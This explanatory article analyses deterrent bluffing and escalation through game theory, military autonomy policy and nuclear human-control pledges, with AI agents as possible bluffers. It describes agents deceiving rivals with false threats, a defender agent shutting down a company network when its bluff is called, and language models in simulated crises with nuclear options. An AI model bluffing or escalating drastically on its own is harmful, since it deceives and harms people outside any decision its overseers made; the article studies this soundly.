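# Deterrence by bluff between AI agents and the risk of escalation

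## What is a deterrent bluff, and where could AI agents try one?

A bluff is a threat or claim of strength that its sender cannot or will not back up. A deterrent bluff is meant to keep another party from acting. Governments have bluffed each other in crises for centuries, and firms bluff their competitors. AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, could also bluff, sometimes against other agents.

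A shipping company, for example, might leave the defence of its network to such an agent. A criminal group's agent has taken over one outlying machine and found the way to the customer database. The defender threatens to wipe every server the intruder is working from if the intruder touches the database. The defender has no access to those servers, but the intruder can't check. Suppose the database is worth $2 million to the criminals and rebuilding the servers would cost them $8 million. If the intruder puts the chance that the defender will carry out the threat at *p*, going ahead has an expected value of 2 − 8*p* million dollars. This is negative when *p* is above 25%, so the bluff works if the intruder thinks the threat is more than 25% likely to be real. If the bluff fails, the company loses the database, and the next intruder may learn that the defender's threats are empty.

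### The basic terms

Deterrence means dissuading another party from acting by convincing it that acting isn't worth it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives two ways to do this: show the attacker that the attack will probably fail, or that its consequences will be unacceptable whether or not it succeeds. The guard above tried the second. It could also have bluffed in the first way, by falsely claiming that it had already encrypted the database. The paper also quotes the strategy scholars Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who say deterrence is hard to study because it "succeeds when nothing happens". An intruder that stays out may have taken the threat seriously, or may never have wanted the database.

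Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in the 1960s, means using a threat to make another party change what it is doing. An example is "Leave this network within ten minutes." Scholars have generally found compellence harder to achieve than deterrence, probably in part because the target has to give in visibly, whereas a party that has been deterred can pretend it never planned to act.

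Capability is what a party is able to do, and resolve is how much it is willing to suffer to do it. The guard in the example lacks capability. If it could wipe the servers but its owner would never accept the lawsuits, it would lack resolve instead. In both cases the threat is a bluff, and the shortfall is private information, which a party knows about itself and others do not. Credibility is how likely others think the sender is to carry out a threat or promise. It is the *p* in the example. Because it is the listener's estimate, it can be high even when the sender has no capability.

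The guard's message was cheap talk, meaning that the guard gave up nothing by sending it, it bound nobody, and the intruder could not check it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information when the sender and receiver have similar enough interests. A guard and a thief share few interests, though both would rather avoid a damaging fight.

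Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether deliberate, accidental or an unforeseen result of a deliberate act. Suppose the intruder calls the bluff, defying the threat because it believes the guard will not carry it out. The guard has no counterstrike, so it takes the one drastic measure it has and shuts down the whole company network. Ships then sit in port for a day, which neither side intended.

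### What a bluff is not

People often use "bluffing" for any kind of strategic deception, including kinds that have opposite effects. A bluffer claims more strength than it has to prevent an attack or win a concession, while a party that feigns weakness usually wants to invite an attack it is ready for. Network defenders, for example, set up decoy servers that look unprotected so that intruders will attack them and the defenders can record what the intruders do.

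Deliberate ambiguity involves no false claim. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and its neighbours have to plan for the possibility that it does. An ambiguous party may be strong or weak, so ambiguity can hide the same weakness as a bluff, but nobody can later catch the party in a lie.

An understated signal is an announcement milder than the action that follows. For example, an agent might announce a "limited response" and then disable a power grid. Its rival, having prepared for something small, is neither deterred by the announcement nor ready for the attack. An understated signal misrepresents what a party is about to do, whereas feigned weakness misrepresents what it has. Both bluffs and understated signals leave a signal-action gap, a difference between what an agent announced and what it then did. An agent that bluffs does less than it announced, and one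 that understates does more, so an observer who records only the size of the gap will miss this difference.

### How an agent comes to send a threat

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, so that actions that led to more numerical reward become more frequent. If the designers let the agent send messages, sending a message is one of its actions. If rivals back off after it sends "I am strong" and it gets more reward as a result, it will send that message more often, including when it is weak, without needing a concept of lying.

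A language-model agent chooses its actions differently. A large language model, trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions, receives a description of the situation in words. It writes out some reasoning, then a message and a choice of action, and a surrounding program sends the message and carries out the action. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, so the two categories of agent overlap. The model usually picks its words at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same situation can produce different choices. The data company Scale AI measured this variation in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). Working with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, it asked eight leading models each of its questions about nuclear escalation five times. On average, a model gave the same answer all five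 times for only 43% of the questions, with individual models ranging from 25% to 72%.

That matters for threats because nothing in such a set-up forces an agent to do what its message said. A language-model agent may also announce a capability it lacks because it has misread its own list of tools. This is still a bluff under the definition used here, since the agent cannot back the claim. The rival receives the same words in either case, and would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether the false claim was strategic or a mistake.

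### Three arenas

In a military crisis the parties are states, and the threats concern force. Escalation means more violence or a wider war, as when a warning shot is followed by a strike on a radar station and then strikes on cities, or when a third country is drawn in. Autonomy mainly adds speed. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary in Small Wars Journal, the researcher Gerald Mako warns that if one side fields swarms that engage targets without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, and the two sets of software could escalate the fighting before anyone can intervene. Mako calls this a "flash crash" on the battlefield, after the collapse of US share prices on 6 May 2010, when automated selling fed a steep fall that mostly reversed within about half an hour.

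In cyber conflict the parties may be states, criminal groups or companies, and they often don't know who is on the other side. An attack can escalate from snooping to theft to destruction, or spread from its intended target to hospitals that use the same software. The conflict can also extend beyond cyberspace if a government answers an intrusion with sanctions or missiles. Claims of strength are especially hard to check here because an attacker who demonstrates a way into a system may give the defender enough information to block it.

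In markets, an established seller might bluff by threatening to undercut any newcomer until the newcomer goes broke, when it lacks the cash to keep prices that low for a month. Escalation here means a price war that pushes prices below cost or spreads to other products. In financial markets, it can also mean a cascade of orders that draws in firms that had no part in the dispute. Sellers often send the message through the price itself. A posted price that a customer can accept binds the seller, at least for that sale, so it commits the seller more than a verbal threat does.

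### How far agents act alone in late 2026

Writers on weapons classify autonomy by a person's role in the "loop" of choosing and attacking a target. The Arms Control Association gives the usual distinctions in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets unaided, but the human can stop it. A fully automated system leaves the human out. These distinctions are less firm than they look. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the premise that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

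The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some kinds are exempt from this review. The most relevant exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks, such as incoming missiles, that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle themselves. The supervisor has the least time to object in these cases.

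The directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. An agent that only writes and sends warnings is presumably not a weapon. On a plain reading, the directive, which is the main American rule on autonomy in war, therefore does not cover sending a bluff, though other rules may well do so.

The Pentagon also wants to field more unmanned systems quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, with an initial capability due by 1 October 2027. Despite the command's name, its approved mission is largely to build cheap unmanned systems in quantity, and a person can steer an unmanned system the whole way.

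In Ukraine, AI handles reconnaissance, target recognition and navigation, but no fielded application runs the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it. Unmanned systems completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software modules that developers can fit to various drones. Some modules take over the last stretch of a drone's approach to its target. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that fully automatic interceptor drones did not exist yet, though his side had "partly implemented" the idea in some devices.

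One report contradicts this picture. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Both accounts may be right, since a single test two years ago doesn't mean such weapons are in regular service. But a drone developer has an obvious interest in being believed, and outsiders cannot check the claim. Mako notes that disputed claims like this one can shape doctrine and procurement long before anyone settles the facts. If so, a false claim about autonomous weapons could influence a rival as much as a true one.

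In cyber defence, software has for years blocked connections and cut infected machines off from a network without human approval, because an intrusion can spread in minutes. But many countries forbid companies to retaliate by breaking into an attacker's machines, and states keep most of their own rules for offensive operations secret, so outsiders can only guess how far any state lets an agent retaliate alone. Markets give software the most freedom. Trading programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, and online sellers let programs change prices all day. People set the limits beforehand and step in when something breaks. Most of these programs are much narrower than a language-model agent and send only prices and quantities, not written messages.

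### Who decides on nuclear use

By Scale AI's count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared, in varying words, that people will keep control over any use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's list of these statements has none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026 it promised always to keep a human "in the loop", both in preparing the president's decisions on nuclear use and in carrying them out. |
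| United Kingdom | In June 2022 it promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. |
| France | In August 2022, jointly with the US and the UK, it promised human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. |
| China | In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden together affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
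| Russia | In its national report to a 2026 treaty conference it gave human involvement and judgment "a decisive role" in the nuclear field. |
| India | In February 2026 its foreign secretary promised that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". |
| Pakistan | In a submission to the UN it backed meaningful human control over nuclear use and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. |

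The American, British and French texts also cover the actions that inform a decision, which would seem to include early warning and analysis, while the joint Chinese-American sentence covers only the decision itself. Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it says, the phrase has no clear legal definition. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the United States affirms human "control" for nuclear decisions but only human "judgement" for conventional force. A commander could arguably exercise judgement just by deciding when to switch a system on.

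Nobody enforces the principle that humans should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complains that there are no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms, and that the nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. The UN General Assembly, in its resolution 80/23, took note of the Chinese-American affirmation and urged others to make similar ones. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under human control, but that all nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

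By the earlier definition, the declarations are close to cheap talk, since they are easy to make and no outsider can check them. They are probably sincere, though, because few leaders would want to give that decision away. The larger gap is in the analysis that comes before the decision. Scale AI, which opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions, points out that AI tools may still shape the analysis that reaches the people who do decide. A president could keep control of the decision and still go to war because of a mistaken AI-written estimate that the other side is bluffing.

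### Fielded systems and simulated ones

The fielded military systems described above steer, recognise and intercept, but none issues threats on its own. At the command level, Fujimoto and Benz describe software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of attack to soldiers. They expect the newest language models to be built into such tools, which are still some way from an agent that conducts a crisis.

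Some AI agents do conduct crises in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers and could send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model made up the consequences. Scale AI's test, which collected about 380,000 model answers to 151 written scenarios, is even further from a deployed system. In both studies, the models controlled no real weapons, and no officer or lawyer could intervene between their answers and the outcome. Their behaviour is evidence about how models would act if a government delegated such decisions to them. The seven declarations rule out that delegation for nuclear use but leave it open for nearly everything below it. Firms already delegate trading and pricing decisions to programs, so experiments on such programs test software much like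 what firms already run.

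## Why does bluffing pay, and when does it end in a fight?

The guard in the shipping company's network could scare off the intruder as long as the intruder put the chance of a real threat above 25%. That calculation treated the intruder's estimate as fixed. But an intruder that knows guards have reason to lie will trust them less, and a guard that expects distrust may reconsider lying. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show where these adjustments settle. Political scientists built most of the relevant models to explain wars, so the parties in them are usually states, but the reasoning applies to any two parties with something to divide or defend and a way of fighting over it that causes losses.

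### Why a peaceful deal should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars keep happening even though both sides suffer losses from fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize, such as a piece of territory, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*. Fighting causes losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, measured as shares of the prize. A war is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, which together is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> less than the whole prize. Any peaceful split that gives A more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> but less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> would leave both sides better off than a war.

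Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would rather accept any split that gives each at least $31. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize is divisible. The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because money or concessions elsewhere can make up for an indivisible prize. Lotteries can also help, and Mafia families have reportedly used them to share out construction contracts.

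So a state's strength or desire for territory isn't enough to explain why it went to war. Something must also have stopped the two sides from finding a split that both preferred to fighting. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for this. One is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, for example because it will be stronger next year and will then ask for more. The other is that a side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, which can lead it to bluff.

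The two problems can make each other worse. If attacking first improves a side's chance of winning, each side needs a larger share to accept a deal instead of attacking, so fewer deals work for both. If fighting would cost each side 10% of the prize, no deal can hold once striking first rather than second raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Below that threshold a deal is still possible, but each side has less room to misjudge the other's strength.

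### A risky offer

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 10. B may be strong or weak, and only B knows which.

| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning a war | 60% | 30% |
| What a war is worth to B | 50 | 20 |
| What a war is worth to A | 30 | 60 |
| Shares for B that suit both sides at least as well as war | 50 to 70 | 20 to 40 |

A deal exists in both cases, but no single split falls inside both ranges. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. If A offers 50, both a strong and a weak B accept, and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A ends up with 30. Let *s* be the chance that B is strong. The low offer is worth 80(1 − *s*) + 30*s* = 80 − 50*s* to A, which is more than the 50 it gets from the higher offer whenever *s* is below 0.6.

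At *s* = 0.3 the low offer is worth 65, so A makes it, and war follows 30% of the time. A knowingly accepts this risk in return for a better deal when B turns out to be weak. Fearon shows that under broad conditions a party in A's position will run some such risk, provided its own costs of fighting are not too large.

A can't find out whether B is strong just by asking. If A believed the answer "I am strong" and raised its offer from 20 to 50, a weak B would gain 30 by giving that answer. Both kinds of B would therefore give it, and A would learn nothing and go back to offering 20. A strong B can't get A to believe the truth unless it does something that a weak B would lose too much by copying. Fearon proves more generally that if sending a message does not itself change B's payoff, and A does not pick its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is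 the same as if B had said nothing.

He sees this in the crisis of July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed few minds in Berlin. A few days later the German chancellor worried that France and Britain might in turn take German mobilisation for a bluff. Historians still dispute whether German leaders wanted the war, so the case shows how a true warning can fail, but it doesn't prove that this failure caused the war.

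The Russo-Japanese war of 1904 is a clearer case of private information about capability. Russian leaders were nearly certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, and he had better grounds for his estimate, including a far superior intelligence service. Japan couldn't use what it knew to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

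### Would better diplomacy help?

A's single take-it-or-leave-it offer is a crude kind of diplomacy, and a mediator who hears each side in private might do better. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, study all possible bargaining procedures at once. They use the revelation principle, a theorem that any outcome of a bargaining procedure can also be reached by a simpler one in which each side has reason to report its private information truthfully. They also require that either side can always reject a deal and fight.

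They find that some procedures always keep the peace if the parties are unsure only about how much fighting would harm the other side, which scholars often treat as a measure of resolve. But no procedure can guarantee peace if the parties are unsure about each other's strength and war would do little enough harm.

The example above falls just inside the dangerous region. A settlement that never fails must give a strong B at least 50. It must give a weak B the same, or a weak B would claim to be strong. That leaves A with 50 at most. But when *s* is 0.3, going to war is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 51 to A, so A refuses, and no mediator can fix this by arranging the talks differently.

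A small change in the costs can make a peaceful settlement possible. If fighting cost each side 11, war would be worth 50 to A and 49 to a strong B, and a mediator could propose 51 for A and 49 for B, which everyone would accept. Fey and Ramsay also show that an outside party can sometimes buy peace with a subsidy. With the original costs, paying A 1 on condition of peace would be just enough to make a settlement acceptable to everyone.

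However, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) presents a model in which diplomatic statements alone can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. In this model, a threatened state can build arms, seek new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. One plausible reason for the result is that a threat might provoke an arms build-up, so a party that cares little about the issue would rather keep quiet.

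### A game of threats

A second model fits the guard and the intruder better than the bargaining example does. In that example A made the first demand, but in deterrence the defender already holds the prize and wants to be left alone.

The defender holds a prize worth *V*. The defender is strong with probability *q*, and only it knows whether it is strong. A strong defender always threatens and will fight. A weak defender cannot fight, and either stays silent or bluffs by sending the same threat. Silence reveals weakness, so the challenger takes the prize. After a threat, the challenger either backs off or calls. If it calls a strong defender, they fight and the challenger loses *c*. If it calls a weak one, it takes the prize, and the defender also suffers a penalty *k* for the caught bluff. For the guard, *k* might be the harm from extra intruders who come after learning that its threats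 are empty.

Let *b* be the share of weak defenders that bluff and *r* the share of threats that the challenger calls. In an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, these two rates hold each other in place. If weak defenders hardly ever bluffed, the challenger would never call, and then every weak defender would gain by bluffing. If they all bluffed, the challenger would (with the numbers used below) always call, and bluffing would stop paying. The bluffing rate settles where the challenger does equally well by calling and by backing off. Calling wins *V* from the bluffers, who make up (1 − *q*)*b* of all games, and loses *c* to the strong defenders, who make up *q*:

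(1 − *q*)*bV* = *qc*, so *b* = *qc* / ((1 − *q*)*V*).

A weak defender must in turn do equally well by bluffing and by staying silent. Silence leaves it with nothing. A bluff keeps the prize with probability 1 − *r* and costs the penalty with probability *r*:

(1 − *r*)*V* = *rk*, so *r* = *V* / (*V* + *k*).

Only strong defenders fight, so fights occur in a share *qr* of games.

Suppose *q* = 0.2, *V* = 1, *c* = 2 and *k* = 1. Then *b* and *r* are both 0.5. Out of 100 defenders, 20 are strong and 80 are weak. Half of the weak defenders stay silent and lose the prize, and the other 40 bluff. The challenger calls half of all threats, so it catches 20 bluffers, lets the other 20 keep the prize and runs into 10 strong defenders. So 10% of games end in a fight, always with a defender who was telling the truth. Bluffers cause these fights by making threats less believable.

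Whether that makes bluffing harmful depends on the comparison. If the challenger could see at once whether a threat was real, it would leave the strong defenders alone and nobody would fight. If defenders could send no threats, the challenger would attack everyone, since it would gain 0.8 from the weak for every 0.4 it lost to the strong, and 20% of games would end in a fight. When defenders can send threats and some of the threats are bluffs, 10% of games end in a fight, and bluffing is the reason for those fights.

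Raising the penalty *k* from 1 to 3 cuts calling from 50% to 25% of threats and fights from 10% to 5% of games, but weak defenders bluff exactly as often as before. The formula for *b* does not contain *k*, because how much bluffing the challenger will tolerate depends on its own gains and losses. A heavier penalty makes each bluff riskier, so the challenger can call less often and still keep bluffers in check. If *k* is zero, the challenger calls every threat and fights return to 20%, the rate without any threats. This matches Fearon's result about free talk in his own model. Threats reduce fighting here only because a bluffer can be penalized.

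A more valuable prize also leads to more fighting. If its value *V* doubles to 2 while *c* stays at 2 and *k* at 1, only a quarter of weak defenders bluff, but the challenger calls two-thirds of threats and the fight rate rises to about 13%.

The model leaves out the danger that a bluffer does something drastic when caught. In the game, a caught bluffer hands over the prize, but the guard in the shipping company shut down the whole network. With the original numbers, the challenger meets a strong defender in 10% of games and catches a bluffer in 20%. If some of those bluffers reacted drastically, the total harm could be much greater than the harm from meeting strong defenders alone.

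### When every bluff works

The formula for *b* reaches 1 when *c* equals (1 − *q*)*V*/*q*, which is 4 with *q* = 0.2 and *V* = 1. When *c* is higher than that, every weak defender bluffs, and a challenger that called would still lose on average. With *c* = 5, its expected gain from weak defenders would be 0.8 and its expected loss to strong ones would be 1.0. The challenger therefore never calls, and nobody fights, even though four in five threats are bluffs.

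The case for bluffing as a source of peace is strongest when bluffs deter every challenge. Weak defenders keep prizes they would lose if they were honest about their strength, and strong defenders go unchallenged. People often make a similar argument about nuclear weapons, that a small chance that a threat is real may be enough to deter an attack because the loss would be so large.

But this peace depends on what the challenger believes. Suppose it comes to think that only 10% of defenders are strong, perhaps because of a faulty intelligence report, while the true share is still 20% and defenders go on bluffing as before. It now expects to gain 0.9 from the weak and lose 0.5 to the strong, a net gain of 0.4 per game, so it calls every threat. Fights rise from none to 20% of games, and the challenger actually loses 0.2 per game on average. A smaller error would be enough to cause this. With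 *c* = 5, the challenger switches from never calling to always calling once its estimate of *q* falls below one in six, and the true figure is one in five.

| Case (*q* = 0.2, *V* = 1) | *c* | *k* | Weak defenders that bluff | Threats the challenger calls | Games that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Heavier penalty for a caught bluff | 2 | 3 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
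| No penalty | 2 | 0 | 50% or more | 100% | 20% |
| Costlier fight | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Costlier fight, challenger thinks *q* is 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

In the stable case, the challenger also has no way to notice its mistake in advance, because it never calls. A challenger that calls half of all threats keeps finding out how many defenders are strong, but one that never calls has to estimate this from spies, rumours and guesswork. It can test the estimate only by calling, and one call in five then starts a very damaging fight.

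### Strong parties that pretend to be weak

The game of threats assumes that a silent defender is weak. In the autumn of 1950 the United States made much the same assumption about China when deciding whether to push on into North Korea. China issued warnings, but American officials saw none of the preparations a country would make for a major war. In late November the American command estimated that China had at most about 70,000 soldiers in Korea, against more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved in over 300,000, who marched by night and froze in place if an aircraft appeared by day. Their counterattack shattered the American offensive.

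China hid an army that might have deterred the Americans. To explain this kind of choice, Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that a strong party in a crisis wants two incompatible things. It wants the other side to think it strong, so that it gets a good deal. But if war comes anyway, it wants the other side to have thought it weak and so to arrive unprepared. In his model, one party makes a demand and the other accepts or refuses. A party that refuses can spend more on arms before the war begins.

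Suppose the prize is 100, each side loses 10 by going to war, and the second party thinks the first is equally likely to be strong or weak. Against an unprepared opponent, the first party wins 80% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. Against an armed opponent, it wins 50% and 25%. The second party loses another 10 by arming, which is worthwhile only if it thinks the first party is more than 20% likely to be strong. In Slantchev's equilibrium, a weak party demands 50 and gets it. A strong party also demands 50 a quarter of the time, passing for weak, and otherwise demands 70. The second party refuses two-thirds of the demands for 70, arms and fights.

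If arming cost 15 instead of 10, the second party would wait until its suspicion reached 40%, and a strong party would feign weakness two-thirds of the time. When surprise is valuable enough compared with the modest deal, a strong party may hope the other side refuses.

Hidden strength makes the game of threats more dangerous too. Suppose that 5 of the 20 strong defenders stay silent. The challenger still attacks every silent defender, because most of them are weak, so it fights those 5. Because there are fewer honest threats, only 30 weak defenders can bluff. The challenger still calls half of all threats, so it fights 7 or 8 of the 15 strong defenders that made one. Fights rise from 10% to 12.5% of games.

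Slantchev also finds equilibria with ordinary bluffing in his model, but he thinks they are less realistic. They depend on the second party always refusing demands above a certain size. A strong party then has to settle for a demand so low that a weak one will copy it. He argues that if the chance of refusal instead rose with the size of the demand, as it does in the equilibrium with feigned weakness, this constraint would disappear and so would the bluffing. The game of threats allows only one kind of threat, so it may overstate how much bluffing would occur if the parties had more options.

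Scholars disagree about the Korean case. Some think China's warnings were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think Beijing wanted the war. Slantchev rejects both views. Even if he is wrong about China, in the model it is risky to conclude that an opponent is weak because it has not shown strength.

### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

A party can also protect itself by neither confirming nor denying that it is armed, as Israel does with nuclear weapons. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) ask whether the world would be safer if inspectors could end such ambiguity. In their model, a small power decides whether to invest in advanced weapons and whether to let inspectors in, and a big power then decides whether to attack. The big power may be a hawk that always attacks, a dove that never does, or an opportunist that attacks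 only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

Inspections can backfire by giving small powers a strong reason to arm, because opportunists will attack any that cannot hide that they are unarmed. Doubt about whether a small power is armed gives it some protection even without weapons. Consider a simplified version with only opportunists, where the big power gains 1 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 2 by attacking an armed one. The small power loses 1 by arming, and an attack makes it lose 10 if it is unarmed and 5 if it is armed. With inspections, every small power arms and nobody attacks. With full ambiguity, only a third of small powers need to arm for the big power to break even on average by attacking, and it attacks a fifth of the time. Ambiguity therefore leads to far fewer weapons but some attacks, a third of which hit an armed country.

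Such attacks, which Baliga and Sjöström call mistakes, are the drawback of ambiguity. In the full model, every kind of big power prefers ambiguity when weapons are fairly expensive, because the small power then relies on doubt instead of buying them. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has. If weapons are so expensive that the small power wouldn't buy them even under inspection, the usual view is right and the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. The small power may lose from ambiguity even when the big power gains. In the example, it loses 2 on average under ambiguity and 1 with inspections.

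In this model, an armed country doesn't show its weapons because a big power could take the display as a sign that the country is reckless and might share them with terrorists. Hummel (2015) gives another reason in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*. A country may face one rival that would attack it if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were growing strong, so its best option may be to keep both unsure of its strength.

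Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows why a state might keep its enemies in doubt about its weapons, and how that can lead to war. By the late 1990s Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam told his inner circle this but refused to remove the doubt in public, because he thought that doing so would encourage enemies such as Iran to attack. The doubt may have helped to restrain Iran, but in 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, largely because it believed the weapons existed.

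### Do real actors play this way?

To reach equilibrium, the players have to know *q*, *V*, *c* and *k*, know that the other side knows them too, and work out the right rates. The equilibrium with partial bluffing is especially fragile, because at those rates the challenger does equally well by calling or backing off and so has no reason to call exactly half the time.

The standard answer to this last problem, which Baliga and Sjöström use for their own model, is that nobody has to randomise if the players differ in ways that others can't see. Some weak defenders may face a small penalty for being caught bluffing and always bluff, while others face a large one and never bluff. A challenger that can't tell them apart faces the same odds as if each had chosen at random.

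The broader objection is harder to answer, and Fearon grants part of it. In his model, rational parties disagree about who would win only because they have different information. Real analysts with the same information can disagree because war is complicated, and he suggests that this may be the more important cause. If leaders were fully rational, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them think the rival is stronger than they had assumed. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. If that pattern is general, a tough stance may persuade others that a party is willing to fight but do little to change their estimate of how strong it is, whether or not the party is bluffing.

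Fearon argues that nobody can say how much irrationality matters without first knowing what rational parties would do. The game of threats is useful as that baseline even if nobody plays the equilibrium. With *q* = 0.2, a gullible challenger that backs off from every threat never fights, however much the defenders bluff, while a cynical one that calls every threat fights in 20% of games, even if no weak defender bluffs. In both cases, the share of games that end in a fight is *qr*. The bluffing rate affects this share only by changing how often challengers call, and a challenger that misjudges how often defenders bluff will call too often or too rarely.

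## What makes a threat believable when a machine carries it out?

A challenger is less likely to misjudge a threat if strong defenders do something that bluffers would lose too much by imitating. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal.

Suppose a defender holds an island that is worth either 10 or 3 to it, and only the defender knows which. It would lose 5 by fighting off an attack. If the island is worth 10, the defender is resolute and would fight, because fighting would leave it 5 better off than surrendering. If the island is worth 3, the defender is irresolute and would surrender, because fighting would leave it 2 worse off. The challenger wants to attack only an irresolute defender.

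### Paying in advance

The defender could hold a military exercise that costs 4. An irresolute defender would not pay 4 to keep something worth 3, even if the exercise were sure to work. A resolute defender would pay, because it would end up with 6 by scaring off the challenger this way and 5 by fighting instead. Fearon called this "sinking costs" in 1997, because the money is gone whatever happens next.

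An AI agent can spend its owner's money in the same way, but this is informative only if the spending hurts whoever decides on it. If a learning agent's reward leaves out the cost of exercises, the agent will hold them whether it is resolute or not, and a rival that knows this will ignore them. Cheap hardware causes a similar problem, because if drones bring the cost of the exercise down to 2, an irresolute defender can afford it too.

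*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such signals cheap but still credible. Before the defender knows how much the island will matter, it commits, through a law or an automated system, to a rule that links its resolve to a visible action. The system might fire some old ammunition if the island turns out to be worth 10 and do nothing if it is worth 3. The ammunition can cost almost nothing because the defender no longer chooses whether to send the signal. The rule can also be reversed, so that doing nothing signals resolve. This saves money for a defender that expects to be resolute, because it fires ammunition only in the unlikely case that it is not.

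The defender would still decide whether to fight. But the system would have to measure resolve, and an irresolute defender would gain 3 by tampering with the system. The signal works only if the challenger believes tampering is impossible.

### Making it painful to back down

A public pledge to fight hurts the defender only if the defender breaks it. Leaders who threaten and then back down may lose support at home, which scholars call an audience cost. Fearon calls making such a pledge "tying hands". A resolute defender prefers a pledge to an exercise because it keeps the full 10 if the pledge works.

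Whether a bluffer would copy the pledge depends on the penalty for breaking it. With a penalty of 1, an irresolute defender under attack would back down and lose 1 rather than fight and lose 2, so it may well make the pledge anyway and gamble that no attack will come. With a penalty of 4, it would rather fight, so its pledge is no longer a bluff. A penalty can make an irresolute defender willing to fight, but it can't arm a defender that has no weapons, which is why the penalty *k* in the game of threats only made bluffing riskier.

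Binding pledges deter well but make war more likely when deterrence fails. Suppose half of defenders are irresolute and one challenger in ten will attack no matter what. If defenders signal with exercises, war breaks out in 5% of cases, when such a challenger meets a resolute defender. If all defenders make pledges that they would rather fight than break, war breaks out in 10% of cases. Sawada and colleagues find that penalties for breaking a pledge also produce more war than exercises do when they are too small to stop bluffing, because challengers sometimes attack a defender who turns out to be resolute, as in the game of threats.

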